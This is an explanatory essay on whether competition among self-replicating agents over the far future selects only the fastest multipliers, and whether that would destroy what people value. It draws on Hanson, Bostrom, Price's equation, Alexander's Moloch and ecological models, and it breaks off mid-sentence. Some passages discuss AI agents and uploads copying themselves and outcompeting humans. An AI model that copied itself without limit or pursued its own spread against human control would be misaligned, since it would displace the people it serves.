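# Natural selection and the long-term future: whether only the best replicators survive, and whether they would be good

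## The question, and the evolutionary ideas behind it

Natural selection shaped life on Earth, and several writers have argued that it will also determine what the far future contains if many independent agents compete for the resources of space and no common authority restrains them. Two lineages sharing a region of space are enough to illustrate the problem. A lineage is a line of descent whose members pass their ways of living on to their descendants. One lineage spends part of its wealth on giving its members good lives, with comfort, play, friendship and art, while the other spends everything on multiplying. The question is which of them will still exist in a million years.

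The economist Robin Hanson has given one answer. In *The Great Filter*, an essay on why the sky looks empty of advanced life, Hanson (1998) argued that competition among space colonists should push them towards the fastest growth they can manage, because others will outnumber those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate. Hanson (2003) put it more bluntly in *Re: Evolution*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, writing that short of unified control over the universe, "the only natural preferences are those that result in the 'most' progeny". On this view the second lineage ends up with almost everything. The view combines ordinary evolutionary theory with assumptions about growth, inheritance and space that the theory does not supply.

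### What selection requires

Biologists usually take the conditions for selection from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three. Individuals must differ from one another (variation). The differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential success). The offspring of successful parents must tend to be successful too (inheritance). When all three hold, the variants that reproduce faster make up a growing share of the population, and that change in shares is selection. Fitness here means a variant's rate of increase relative to its competitors in a given environment.

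The conditions require neither genes nor scarcity. Any correlation between parent and offspring will do, and Lewontin named cultural inheritance as one possibility. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster than the other, because the slower strain's share of the population falls even though it has enough food. The same reasoning answers a natural first objection to Hanson, that space is so large that nobody needs to compete.

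The conditions are a good guide, but they have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* describes two variants that have the same average number of offspring, but one reproduces at half the age of the other. The early breeder takes over because it multiplies faster, even though a count of offspring per parent shows no difference. The entry also describes populations that meet the conditions and still settle into a stable mixture of types, which is one reason to doubt that a single fastest multiplier must win.

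### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, published an equation that splits any change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a number that measures some trait, say the percentage of income an agent spends on good lives, and z̄ is its average over the population. The left side is the change in that average from one generation to the next. An agent's fitness, w, is its contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution. The first term on the right is the covariance of fitness with the trait. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more descendants, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the two are unrelated. The second term covers transmission, where Δz is the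 difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E is the average over all parents, weighted by how many offspring they have.

In a population where half the agents spend 10% of their income on good lives and half spend nothing, the average is 5%. If the spenders have a fitness of 0.9 and the others 1.1, the spenders' descendants make up 45% of the next generation. If children live exactly as their parents did, the average falls by half a percentage point to 4.5%, and the covariance term accounts for the whole drop. If schooling instead makes every child spend half a point more than its parent, the transmission term is plus half a point and the average stays at 5%. Selection is still acting on that population, but schooling offsets its effect. Values that parents teach, or that designers build in, enter the equation through the transmission term whenever they make offspring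 differ from their parents.

The Price equation is always true, and critics object to it for that reason. Gardner reports that they compare it to a footballer's recipe for winning, which is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that, and that the equation defines selection rather than predicting what it will do. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, defends it in a similar way but concedes that its abstract form holds too little information to follow a population through many rounds of selection. This is a serious gap for a forecast over a million years, because the forecaster has to add claims about which traits raise fitness, by how much and for how long, and the equation does not support those claims.

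### A small advantage over a long time

Suppose the first lineage grows at 1.00% a year and the second at 1.01%. A gap of that size would arise if growth were proportional to the share of income reinvested and the first lineage spent about a hundredth of its income on good lives. Suppose also that the second lineage starts as one part in a million of the total. With continuous growth, the ratio of the second to the first rises by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 10,000 years. The second lineage therefore reaches half the total after

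t = ln(1,000,000) / 0.0001 ≈ 138,000 years.

It makes up less than 1% of the population for the first 92,000 of those years, so an observer could easily overlook it. It then takes about as long again to grow from 1% to 99%.

The time a lineage needs to take over grows only logarithmically with its initial rarity, so one that began as one part in a trillion would take twice as long as one that began as one part in a million. Still, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove for a related model that selection can take arbitrarily long if the better variant starts out rare enough. The size of the gap between the growth rates matters more. If the gap were a tenth as large, with rates of 1.000% and 1.001%, the faster lineage would still have only about 2% of the total after a million years.

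The slower lineage never shrinks in any of this. It grows by 1% every year and loses only its share.

The example assumes that both growth rates stay constant for more than ten times as long as humans have had writing, farming or towns. It also assumes perfect inheritance, so that no descendant of the second lineage ever takes up painting. It ignores luck, which can wipe out a small lineage before its advantage has much effect. It assumes that neither lineage attacks, taxes, absorbs or imitates the other. The assumption that is most clearly false is that growth has no limit. Growth of 1% a year for 138,000 years multiplies a population by 10^600, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A population that began with a single atom would need all of them after about 18,000 years, and by then the faster lineage's share would have grown from one part in a million to about six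 parts in a million.

Hanson saw the same limit, and wrote that historic rates of population growth, which he put at above 0.001% a year, would take much less than a million years to exceed what physics allows. His lower bound is too low, since growth at exactly 0.001% would give only a 22,000-fold increase in a million years, but 0.02% would be enough to use up the atoms. The arithmetic of compounding is sound, but it can't show whether the faster multiplier would still win after free growth had ended, when most of the contest would take place.

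### Why "fittest" does not mean "best"

Natural selection involves no foresight or design. A gene variant can spread because it is copied more often than the alternatives, even if the eventual result benefits neither the organisms nor the variant. Lewontin discusses a case in house mice. Certain gene variants get into more than half the sperm of a male with one copy, and so they spread. A mouse that inherits a copy from both parents dies or is sterile, depending on the variant. In a small population, a variant that causes sterility can spread until every mouse has two copies. The population then dies out, and the variant disappears with it.

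The phrase "survival of the fittest" comes from the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer. Thomas Henry Huxley complained in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894) that "fittest" suggests "best", which has a moral flavour. Fitness depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, Huxley wrote, the fittest plants might be nothing but lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, which few people would consider better than an oak wood. Fitness measures how fast a variant increases in a given place, so a change of climate can reverse the ranking even if the organisms stay the same.

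A more careful optimist may grant all this but argue that evolution can perhaps be trusted to carry on, because it has already led from molecules to minds, language and science. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, calls this the Panglossian view and gives two reasons against it. First, the record is a biased sample. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, every observer would still live on one of the others and look back on a long run of success. Second, a real trend can end when conditions change, even if it was close to inevitable while it lasted. These objections remove a ground for confidence, but they do not show that the future will be bad. Bostrom also describes futures in which complexity keeps growing while everything of value disappears.

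Whether survival could still be evidence of worth, or even a kind of worth, is a question for ethics rather than biology.

### Multiplying, lasting and spreading

"Which of the two is there in a million years?" could mean which lineage has more members, whether each still exists, or which occupies more of space. A lineage can multiply fast, last long or spread far without doing the other two.

The first two differ in a model that Lo and Zhao use. In every generation the environment is in one of two states, and each individual bets on one of them. Those who bet correctly have, say, two offspring each, and the rest have none. If the first state comes up 70% of the time, a lineage whose members all bet on it has the highest expected number of offspring, 1.4 per individual, but it dies out the first time the other state comes up. A lineage that splits its bets 70 to 30 expects only 1.16 per individual,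 but it always has survivors, and over many generations it grows by an average of 8% to 9% per generation. No other split does better in the long run.

Steady reproduction is an advantage even where extinction is not a danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* compares an organism that has two offspring every year with one that alternates between one and three. Both average two a year, but after ten years the steady line has 1,024 descendants and the variable line has 243. (The entry gives 512 for the steady line, which is the figure after nine years.) So if "fast" means a high average in the short run, the fast lineage can lose to a slower and more cautious one. Over very long times, the growth rate that matters already accounts for bad years.

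Spreading is different again, because a lineage could fill a single star system with enormous numbers of descendants and never leave it, while a much smaller one sends a ship to every star within reach. The smaller lineage would hold more territory, which probably matters more the longer the race goes on. As Bostrom points out, a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light gains resources only in proportion to a power of time, whereas unchecked reproduction is exponential. Population soon catches up with resources, and after that a lineage can grow no larger than its territory can support. Hanson's colonists are in a race to spread, which they can lose by travelling slowly as well as by breeding slowly, and the traits that win such a race need not be the ones that win in a crowded place.

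### Beyond genes

These ideas bear on the far future only if selection applies to more than DNA. Universal Darwinism is the idea that it applies to anything that meets the conditions. Price wanted a general theory of selection, and Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as anything in the universe that is copied. The replicators that matter in this debate are those whose features affect how often they are copied. Hanson similarly broadens the word "gene" to cover whatever physically codes for a creature's behaviour and passes to its descendants, whether in DNA, culture or computer memory.

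Culture is the familiar case. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, oppose birth control and regard large families as a blessing, and Bostrom cites an average of nine births per Hutterite woman. These beliefs lead parents to have more children, whom they teach to believe the same. Firms fit the evolutionary model more loosely. Their routines differ, some routines help them grow, and routines pass on when a firm opens a branch or a rival copies it. But a firm can also drop an unsuccessful routine without going bankrupt, and a child can leave the sect. In the Price equation, cultures and firms therefore often have a large transmission term, so the covariance term accounts for less of the change than it does for bacteria.

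Minds that run as software can literally be copied. An upload is a human mind that runs on a computer after a detailed scan of the brain. Bostrom notes that uploads could copy themselves almost at once and that the copies would need no childhood, so their numbers might double in days or less. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the three conditions to AI agents and adds that the pace of selection depends on the number of generations, not years. If the 0.01% gap in the two-lineage example held per generation, and a generation took a day, the 138,000 steps would take 378 years.

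Small experiments support the basic claim. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built tiny language models that each write out a program, which then trains the next model. Most copies were exact, but a few contained errors. A harmless error in one model appeared in all twenty of its offspring, as inheritance requires. Selection then improved the models. A model that copies its own file makes no errors, and Hintze concludes that it replicates without evolving. That holds for a single lineage that starts from one design, because perfect copying produces no new variants. But two different designs that both copy themselves perfectly still satisfy all three conditions, and the faster one gains on the slower, as in the two-lineage example.

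Learning alters the argument from natural selection more than copying does. Lo and Zhao compare ordinary selection with a Lamarckian process, in which individuals improve by learning and pass on the improvement, and with one in which agents also generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, the last process adapts fastest and ordinary selection slowest. An agent of that kind can change its own habits, or those of its successors, without waiting for a fitter rival to outbreed it. The three conditions don't determine whether it would do so to win or to keep what it values.

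Even the philosopher Maarten Boudry, a prominent sceptic about evolutionary AI doom, accepts the general principle, calling selection "perfectly substrate-neutral" in his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). The disagreement is over who or what controls reproduction. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems get copied, as farmers did with wheat, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines this, as it did for wolves.

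## The argument that competition removes whatever does not help an agent multiply

The pessimistic argument is about open environments, where nobody chooses which agents multiply. Hanson, Bostrom and several later writers have given versions of it that stress different steps. Put together, the argument has six premises:

1. Agents differ in their values, and they pass those values on to their children, copies or successors.
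2. Some values lead their holders to gain resources faster than others do.
3. Selection rewards whoever multiplies or expands fastest.
4. The things people value, such as play, art, love and perhaps consciousness itself, cost resources and are not needed for success.
5. The competition lasts long enough for small advantages to compound, and no one controls it.
6. The result would be bad.

The first three premises apply Lewontin's conditions to values. On their own they imply only that some values will spread at the expense of others, and the values that spread could include kindness or a love of music. Premise 4 rules out that possibility. Its claim that good lives use resources is much easier to defend than its claim that an agent can succeed without a good life, since a rested worker, for instance, may outproduce an exhausted one. Premise 5 allows enough time for small advantages to matter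 and excludes any authority that could tax or forbid the winning strategy. The first five premises are a forecast. Premise 6 is a value judgement, and someone could accept the forecast but welcome the outcome.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole argument about a 26% chance.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

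Bostrom grants that a closer study of evolutionary history might overcome the problem of the biased sample. Most of his paper develops his other objection to the Panglossian view, that a good trend can end. He describes two futures in which the good trend ends even though evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent things.

He calls the first "The Mindless Outsourcers". Some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience then advances until engineers can isolate single abilities within an uploaded mind, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. These modules work together better if they follow a common standard, so competition favours standard ones. An upload can now rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of keeping up the skill, hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually hire an executive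 module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, are less efficient and lose out over time. The economy ends up consisting of modules and larger complexes built from them. Some of these are far more capable than any human, but possibly none of them feels anything.

Bostrom calls such a world "uninhabited" in a sense. The loss is that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to machines as such, because he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He compares the complexes to companies and states, which people generally value only for what they do for conscious beings and close down without regret once they stop doing it.

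The scenario depends on the most efficient units being smaller or larger than a human mind, or built very differently. Bostrom concedes that this may be false. Modules might need to be tailored so closely to one another that human-sized bundles remain the best, and standardisation might prove almost unworkable. He replies that human-type minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurons, which software would lift. The scenario also assumes that a bundle of hired modules would lack consciousness, which Bostrom asks the reader to imagine but doesn't show.

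In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy humour, love, games, dancing, friendship and parenting for their own sake, and Bostrom argues that this is because these tastes helped their ancestors to reproduce. The tastes could stop being useful if conditions changed. The fittest workers of the future might do nothing but dull, repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom considers whether play might survive as a way of advertising one's quality, but doubts it. This scenario assumes less than the outsourcing one because it does not depend on a theory of consciousness. It still assumes that drudgery would be the most productive use of a mind, which Bostrom presents only as a possibility.

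### Why present comfort may not last

Both scenarios look far-fetched from a rich country, where people work less than they could and have fewer children than they could support. Bostrom attributes this to evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human desires evolved under conditions that no longer exist. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm at every opportunity, and few men do. Most people evolved a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough to make them reproduce, but no strong desire for reproductive success itself.

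Bostrom expects that people would become more inclined to have children if technology and society stayed as they are. They might evolve a direct wish for many descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control, and cultural change might have this effect sooner than genetic change. He cites a twin study of Western women in which Roman Catholics had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, while university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Such differences accumulate over generations only if children keep their parents' attitudes.

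Biology also limits how fast a population can grow. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes some fifteen years to mature, so an economy can grow faster than its population and average income can rise. Minds that can copy themselves would not have this limit. If an economy doubled every year, far faster than any economy has grown, while a population of uploads doubled every month, average income would fall by a factor of about 2,000 within the year.

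The reasoning goes back to Thomas Robert Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply until misery checks it. For uploads, making another copy is profitable as long as the copy can earn more than its hardware and energy cost, so copying continues until wages fall to about that cost. Hanson likewise argues on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that factories could produce emulated minds as fast as anyone liked until wages were close to subsistence, where human wages have been for most of history. Bostrom adds that a welfare system that guaranteed every upload a minimum income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt.

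Moving into space would not help for long, because even at the speed of light the settled volume grows only with the cube of time. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of expansion, that volume would grow eightfold. A population growing at 1% a year would grow about 21,000-fold over the same period.

The argument applies even if most uploads do not want copies, because one upload that is eager to copy itself is enough if nobody can stop it. An upload that owned land or power stations and did not copy itself could stay rich while the average upload became poorer, as long as its property was safe.

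### Losing everything, or only losing share

That rich, childless owner shows why "outcompeted" can mean two things, which Bostrom separates. Agents that keep consciousness and do some things for their own sake, which he calls eudaemonic agents, might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out, as usually happens when two species compete for the same niche. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero. The slower lineage in the earlier example, which grew by 1% a year for ever, was outcompeted in this second, milder sense.

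Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever, but he gives a reason why they might escape extinction. Intelligent agents, unlike plants, can make alliances, and advanced ones might be able to bind themselves permanently to an ally. In a general war over resources, some eudaemonic agents could offer their support to the coalition that goes on to win, in exchange for a permanent guarantee.

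He thinks the milder outcome would still be a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would use up matter and energy that could have supported good lives. A person who wants as much good life as possible will count nearly all of the accessible universe as lost, but someone who mainly wants good lives to continue somewhere may feel that a flourishing civilisation of fixed size has lost rather little. Premise 6 is therefore harder to defend if the losers keep what they have.

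Bostrom says he aims to undermine confidence in the Panglossian view, but he sees no strong reason to assume or deny that evolution leads to these futures by default. He is more confident that if it does, only a singleton could prevent them. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, and he warns that such a power could become oppressive.

### The dream time

Hanson is much more confident about the future. His blog essay *This is the Dream Time* (2009) applies the name of a mythical age in Aboriginal belief to the present. He argues that economic growth, like population growth, must slow down, because income that doubled every century for a million years would grow by a factor of about 10^3000. Rich nations now have few children, but groups such as the Hutterites and the Mormons grow much faster than their neighbours. Unless strong central controls prevent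 it, Hanson argues, such groups will in the long run outgrow the economy, and income per person will fall to near subsistence.

The present is an exception because wealth has grown faster than population. Hanson describes it as an age of "delusions", by which he means both false beliefs and values that do nothing for their holders' success. Rich people can hold them because wealth protects them from the consequences. He also argues that humans evolved to put more into charity, morals, leisure and patriotism in times of plenty, because our ancestors could not store much food or other property against a bad year, but allies and a good reputation would last. By ancestral standards, the whole modern era is a time of plenty. He expects our descendants to shake their heads at people who were rich enough to raise many more children but bought advertised products instead.

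On this account, the survival of art and philosophy today is little evidence for or against premise 4, because a rich society can sustain much that does not help its members multiply. Hanson disagrees with the pessimists about premise 6. He says that people living near subsistence will be "basically happy", as he thinks our foraging ancestors were, though he gives little argument for this in the essay.

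A reader of the essay objected that free fertility is an odd assumption, because some creatures will not want to reproduce and those in charge will restrict reproduction where it causes them trouble. Creatures that do not want to reproduce would not prevent selection for those that do, since their own share of the population would shrink. Restrictions could prevent it, and Hanson had made an exception for them, but they would have to apply everywhere, because a region without them could keep sending out settlers.

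Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson found two omissions in the original. He had noticed that cultures now vary less and face weaker selection than they used to, but he hadn't asked how behaviour would change during the dream time, when values can drift with little to correct them. He also hadn't considered how hard and painful it might be to bring selection back. The first omission matters for any forecast because, if selection on human cultures is weak at present, the values that enter the long competition may result more from drift than from fitness.

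### Traps that do not depend on offspring

Selection can have effects before anyone has fallen behind. Bostrom notes that powers that expect to lose a race may cut back on art and leisure in advance. He adds that a single country could not opt out by favouring eudaemonic ways of life at home, because selection would then favour its less scrupulous neighbours. The blogger Scott Alexander described this kind of pressure in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the best-known popular version of the argument. Moloch, a god who demanded child sacrifice, stands for any competition in which people can gain an edge by giving up something they value. Once one competitor does so, the others must follow or lose their place, and they end up roughly where they started relative to one another, but without the thing they valued.

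*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, sets out one of Alexander's examples, a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, less a dollar for every farm that pollutes the lake, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches off the filter, that owner earns $999 and the others earn $699. Each owner is $299 better off without a filter whatever the rest do, but if they all switch off their filters, they earn nothing again. This is negative-sum competition, which leaves everyone worse off than an available agreement would.

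In another example, closer to biology, rats arrive on a fertile island and live at leisure, making art, until their population reaches the most the island can feed. A sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food then loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art.

Alexander gives four reasons why human life has not already gone the same way. Resources are temporarily abundant. Bodies have limits, since a starved worker produces less and pregnancy restricts how often a woman can give birth. Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. And people coordinate through laws, customs and friendships. He expects technology to weaken the first three, leaving coordination, because minds that copy themselves would use up the spare resources and machines would make human workers unnecessary. He agrees with Hanson that this is the dream time,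 and thinks its end would be terrible.

The Nintil reply argues that Alexander's traps assume almost perfect selfishness and weaken if people are even 5% less selfish. Alexander had imagined a country in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or complains. The reply argues that in a real country someone would call the rule absurd over dinner, their family would decline to kill them, and the idea would spread to other households. Real prisoners often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas, and people who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. Even bitter business rivals can cooperate, as the payment companies PayPal and X.com did when they merged on equal terms in 2000. People can also foresee a danger and prepare for it, which evolution cannot do.

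This is a persuasive description of present-day people, and it explains why so few of them live in the traps that theory predicts. It is less reassuring about agents whose character is under selection. The dinner-table revolt works because relatives love one another, and premise 4 gives reason to doubt that such affection would last. Foresight is a better reply because it does not depend on affection. Purely selfish fish farmers who understood their situation would all have reason to sign an enforceable contract. They would still need someone who could enforce it, so the dispute becomes one about premise 5.

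### The Darwinian honeymoon

Schmied argues in *The Darwinian Honeymoon* (2026) that two centuries of improvement are weaker evidence against a future decline than many people think, because agents who are about to lose a competition would probably have seen their lives improve too. A growing system starts by using whatever agents are available, and the easiest way to use them is to give them what they want. When something else later serves growth better, the system replaces those agents or stops looking after them.

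His example is the chicken. Its wild ancestor, the red junglefowl of Southeast Asia, numbered perhaps tens of millions. People domesticated it, and by 1700 there may have been a billion chickens, which got extra food, slept in shelters safe from predators, and mostly died more quickly than they would have in the jungle. (Schmied took the figures from an AI model and had a second instance of the model check them, so they are rough.) Farmers let their birds roam because crowding spread disease. Then vaccines and antibiotics made crowding possible, added vitamin D replaced sunlight, and machines allowed farms with millions of birds. Many laying hens now live in cages with about 61 square inches each, less than a sheet of A4 paper. Breeders have produced meat chickens that reach slaughter weight in about six weeks, often with legs that cannot support them. The conditions chickens lived in up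 to 1700 were a very poor guide to how they would live later.

In a follow-up, *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*, Schmied argues that humans should expect to do better and better for a while whether or not AI eventually outcompetes them, because the growth that produces a successor first benefits whoever is dominant. He does not say that AI will definitely outcompete people, and he does not think that humans will share the fate of chickens, since humans have far more power than chickens ever had. He regards the pattern as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it under strong pressure. Here human welfare tracks the growth of the whole system until that growth no longer benefits humans.

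If rising living standards were 90% likely before a good future and 60% likely before replacement, seeing them should move someone from even odds to 60% confidence in the good future. Progress is still evidence, but only to the extent that it exceeds what a honeymoon would have produced anyway. Schmied also admits that ordinary competition between species does not follow this pattern. Species probably lose most often when they are already doing badly, as the dinosaurs were after the asteroid. The argument applies only where the successor grows out of its predecessor's prosperity, and the single example of a domesticated bird is not enough to establish how common that is.

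Readers on the forum LessWrong disputed the example. One denied that chickens had ever done well, because an animal that depends on the whims of an indifferent owner has no security. That reader thought this made the human case worse, since people depend in a similar way on states and corporations. Others replied that chickens were optimised not by "the world" but by humans, who bred them for their own purposes, which is artificial selection, and could choose to treat them better. This second objection seriously weakens the analogy. By head count, chickens are among the most successful birds that have ever lived, so nothing outcompeted them. Their history shows that animals can multiply without living well, which supports premise 6 more than the idea that growth replaces the agents it began with.

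Another reader argued that people can stop population growth in time. Many people want descendants, but few insist that their descendants want descendants too, so some generation could agree to hold the population steady without giving up much that it cared about. A further comment noted that people find new resources, and better uses for old ones, much faster than they raise children. Both points are reasonable for humans. But agents that copied themselves quickly would multiply faster than they found new resources or better uses for old ones, and the agreement would have to bind those who refused to sign it. Schmied replied that he had deliberately left the mechanisms vague, because his point was only about how strong the evidence from past progress is.

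### Whether Malthus was wrong or early

Schmied remarked in a footnote that the economic miracle of the last two centuries "embarrassed" Malthus, who was perhaps just too early. A reader defended Malthus, who had used America to estimate that a population not limited by resources doubles every 25 years. The United States had about 2.5 million people in 1776, so five doublings would make 80 million in 1901, and the 1900 census counted 76.2 million. The reader argued that Malthus failed to foresee only reliable contraception. A reply pointed out that the population had kept to his rate only until 1900, well before reliable contraception existed. Schmied conceded that "embarrassed" was a bit strong.

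The fall in births began even earlier than the thread suggested. Figures from the economic historian Michael Haines show that white birth rates in the United States declined steadily from at least 1800, when women had about seven children each, and that black fertility declined from at least 1850. Immigration helped to keep the total population close to Malthus's line while families were shrinking. Americans were choosing smaller families for more than a century before the contraceptive pill, so the pill cannot explain most of the decline. This fits Bostrom's view that modern comfort rests partly on what people happen to want, which means that the comfort will last only as long as those wants do.

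*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a blog post by a historian of Rome, makes the wider case against Malthus, arguing that his logic is airtight but his premises have failed. Malthus assumed that the rapid population growth of his time was permanent, but it was a phase that each society has so far passed through once. World population will probably peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many. The historian also argues that Malthus's long run is so long that it almost doesn't matter, because even before industrialization, populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a new farming method usually arrived before they reached the limit.

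That seems right for the history of states and empires. It is less convincing over a million years, and even less so for minds that double in number every month, because the population would catch up before new methods arrived.

Another of the historian's points does apply to uploads. Two societies may both live at the limit of their food supply, with 3,000 calories a day for everyone, yet people in one have tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while people in the other live in thatched huts and pump their water from a well. How well people live on a subsistence income depends partly on what is cheap. An upload on subsistence wages might have pleasant surroundings if they cost almost nothing to simulate. Under strict enough competition, though, even that small cost would put the upload at a disadvantage.

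## Whether selection favours the fastest multiplier

Premise 3 is that selection rewards whoever multiplies or expands fastest. On one reading this is true by definition, since fitness is a rate of increase. The pessimistic argument depends on the stronger claim that a variant that multiplies fastest at the start will still do so once free growth has ended and the territory is full.

### Empty and crowded territory

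The simplest model of a population that runs out of room is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of individuals, and r is the rate at which they multiply in empty territory. K is the carrying capacity, the number at which births only just replace deaths. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, growth stops.

Suppose two variants, sprinters and stayers, live in one territory and share its supplies equally. Sprinters grow at 4% a year when room is plentiful, and the territory could support 1,000 of them. Stayers grow at 2%, but they need less to live on, so the territory could support 1,200 of them. Crowding affects both variants equally, so the N in each one's bracket is the total population.

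If the population starts with ten of each, the sprinters make up 88% of it after about 160 years. The total is then 857, and above that number the stayers grow faster. At a total of 1,000, the sprinters only just replace themselves, while the stayers still grow at 0.33% a year. Every extra stayer then lowers the ration further below what a sprinter needs. The two variants are equal in number again after a little under 700 years, and the stayers make up 99% of the population after about 1,400 years.

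Ecologists call selection for a high r "r-selection" and selection for success under crowding "K-selection". The usual examples are weeds that colonise bare ground, which are r-selected, and trees whose seedlings survive in deep shade, which are K-selected. Biologists now think the division is too coarse for classifying whole species, but the reversal in the example does not depend on the labels. Multiplying fast would remain an advantage only where territory stays empty, as at the frontier of a wave of settlement.

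This is limited comfort, because crowding removes the disadvantage of multiplying slowly but adds one for needing more resources. The stayers won because they could live on less. A lineage whose members need music and leisure as well as energy has a lower carrying capacity than one whose members need only energy, unless the music and leisure make them more productive.

### When rivals can coexist

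The sprinters die out because of competitive exclusion, the principle that two species that depend on the same scarce resource in the same way cannot live together indefinitely. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, on the same food, and one eliminated the other. Wiley (2011) applies this principle to the galaxy in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, and suggests that only one civilisation may be able to dominate, while the rest die out or lose much of their autonomy.

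However, the principle applies only within a single niche. Suppose sprinters and stayers have partly different needs, so that each individual is crowded half as much by a member of the other variant as by a member of its own. Both variants then survive, with about 533 sprinters and 933 stayers. In this kind of model, two competitors coexist if each can increase when it is rare and the other is at its carrying capacity. The growth rate r does not affect whether this condition holds, only how long the population takes to settle.

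A lineage that lived on sunlight close to bright stars might hardly compete with one that mined cold comets. But a technological lineage, unlike a species of *Paramecium*, can redesign its members, so it could breed or build specialists for both habitats. Separate niches therefore preserve different ways of living better than they preserve different values.

Frequency dependence, in which a variant's success depends on how common it is, can also preserve variety. If metal miners and ice miners need each other's products, whichever group is scarcer can charge more and grow faster, so neither takes over. But frequency dependence does not always lead to a stable balance. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied firms that grow by reinvesting their profits. They showed that prices change as some firms grow and others shrink,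 which changes the ranking of firms by profit. The market may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

In other cases there is no ranking at all, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this point about competitiveness in general in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025. He doubts that any single measure of competitiveness exists, and observes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. (That example really shows that the winner depends on the place, which is a separate reason to doubt a single ranking.)

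Three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* form a cycle in which each strain beats one of the others and loses to the other. The first makes a poison that kills the second. The second outgrows the third, because the third's resistance to the poison slows its growth. The third outgrows the first, which is slowed by both resistance and making the poison. On a laboratory plate, where each cell competes only with its neighbours, all three strains persist. In a shaken flask, where every cell meets every other, the first strain kills the second, and then the third outgrows the first and is the only one left. Settlements scattered among the stars would be more like the plate than the flask, at least if rivals could not easily reach one another.

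The theory of selection therefore does not imply that only the best replicators survive. Unrestrained competition could produce something like an ecosystem, with many types that keep changing in response to one another. Carlsmith counts this as a possible advantage of such a world, but he still thinks it could be really bad. Ecosystems are full of parasites, and variety does not improve a mixture of types that all treat their members badly. Whether a lineage that spends part of its wealth on good lives survives depends on whether it can gain ground when it is rare, and the spending alone does not create a niche for it.

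### Selection for patience

A lineage can also overtake a faster starter by saving, because small differences in the share of wealth consumed compound just as small differences in growth rates do. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models a population that grows to the most its environment can sustain. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the highest biological fitness under those limits. They behave as if they gave equal weight to the welfare per head of every generation. They save at the golden rule rate, which gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations (Collins, 2013, *Natural selection and saving*). Saving more than this would leave every generation with less to consume, so selection in this model does not favour unlimited saving.

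The result describes a long-run equilibrium, and real people do not seem to have reached it. Collins points out that saving in rich Western countries is well below the golden-rule level.

Blume and Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992) studies selection by wealth rather than by number of children. Its traders follow fixed rules for how much to save and how to divide their savings among assets that pay off in different circumstances. If one trader's rule always gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything, as Blume and Easley summarise the result in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). A trader achieves this growth rate by saving at least as large a fraction as anyone else and dividing the savings in proportion to the true probabilities. The lineage that split its bets 70 to 30 in Lo and Zhao's model used the same strategy.

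Later work turned the result into a formula. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give each trader a survival index:

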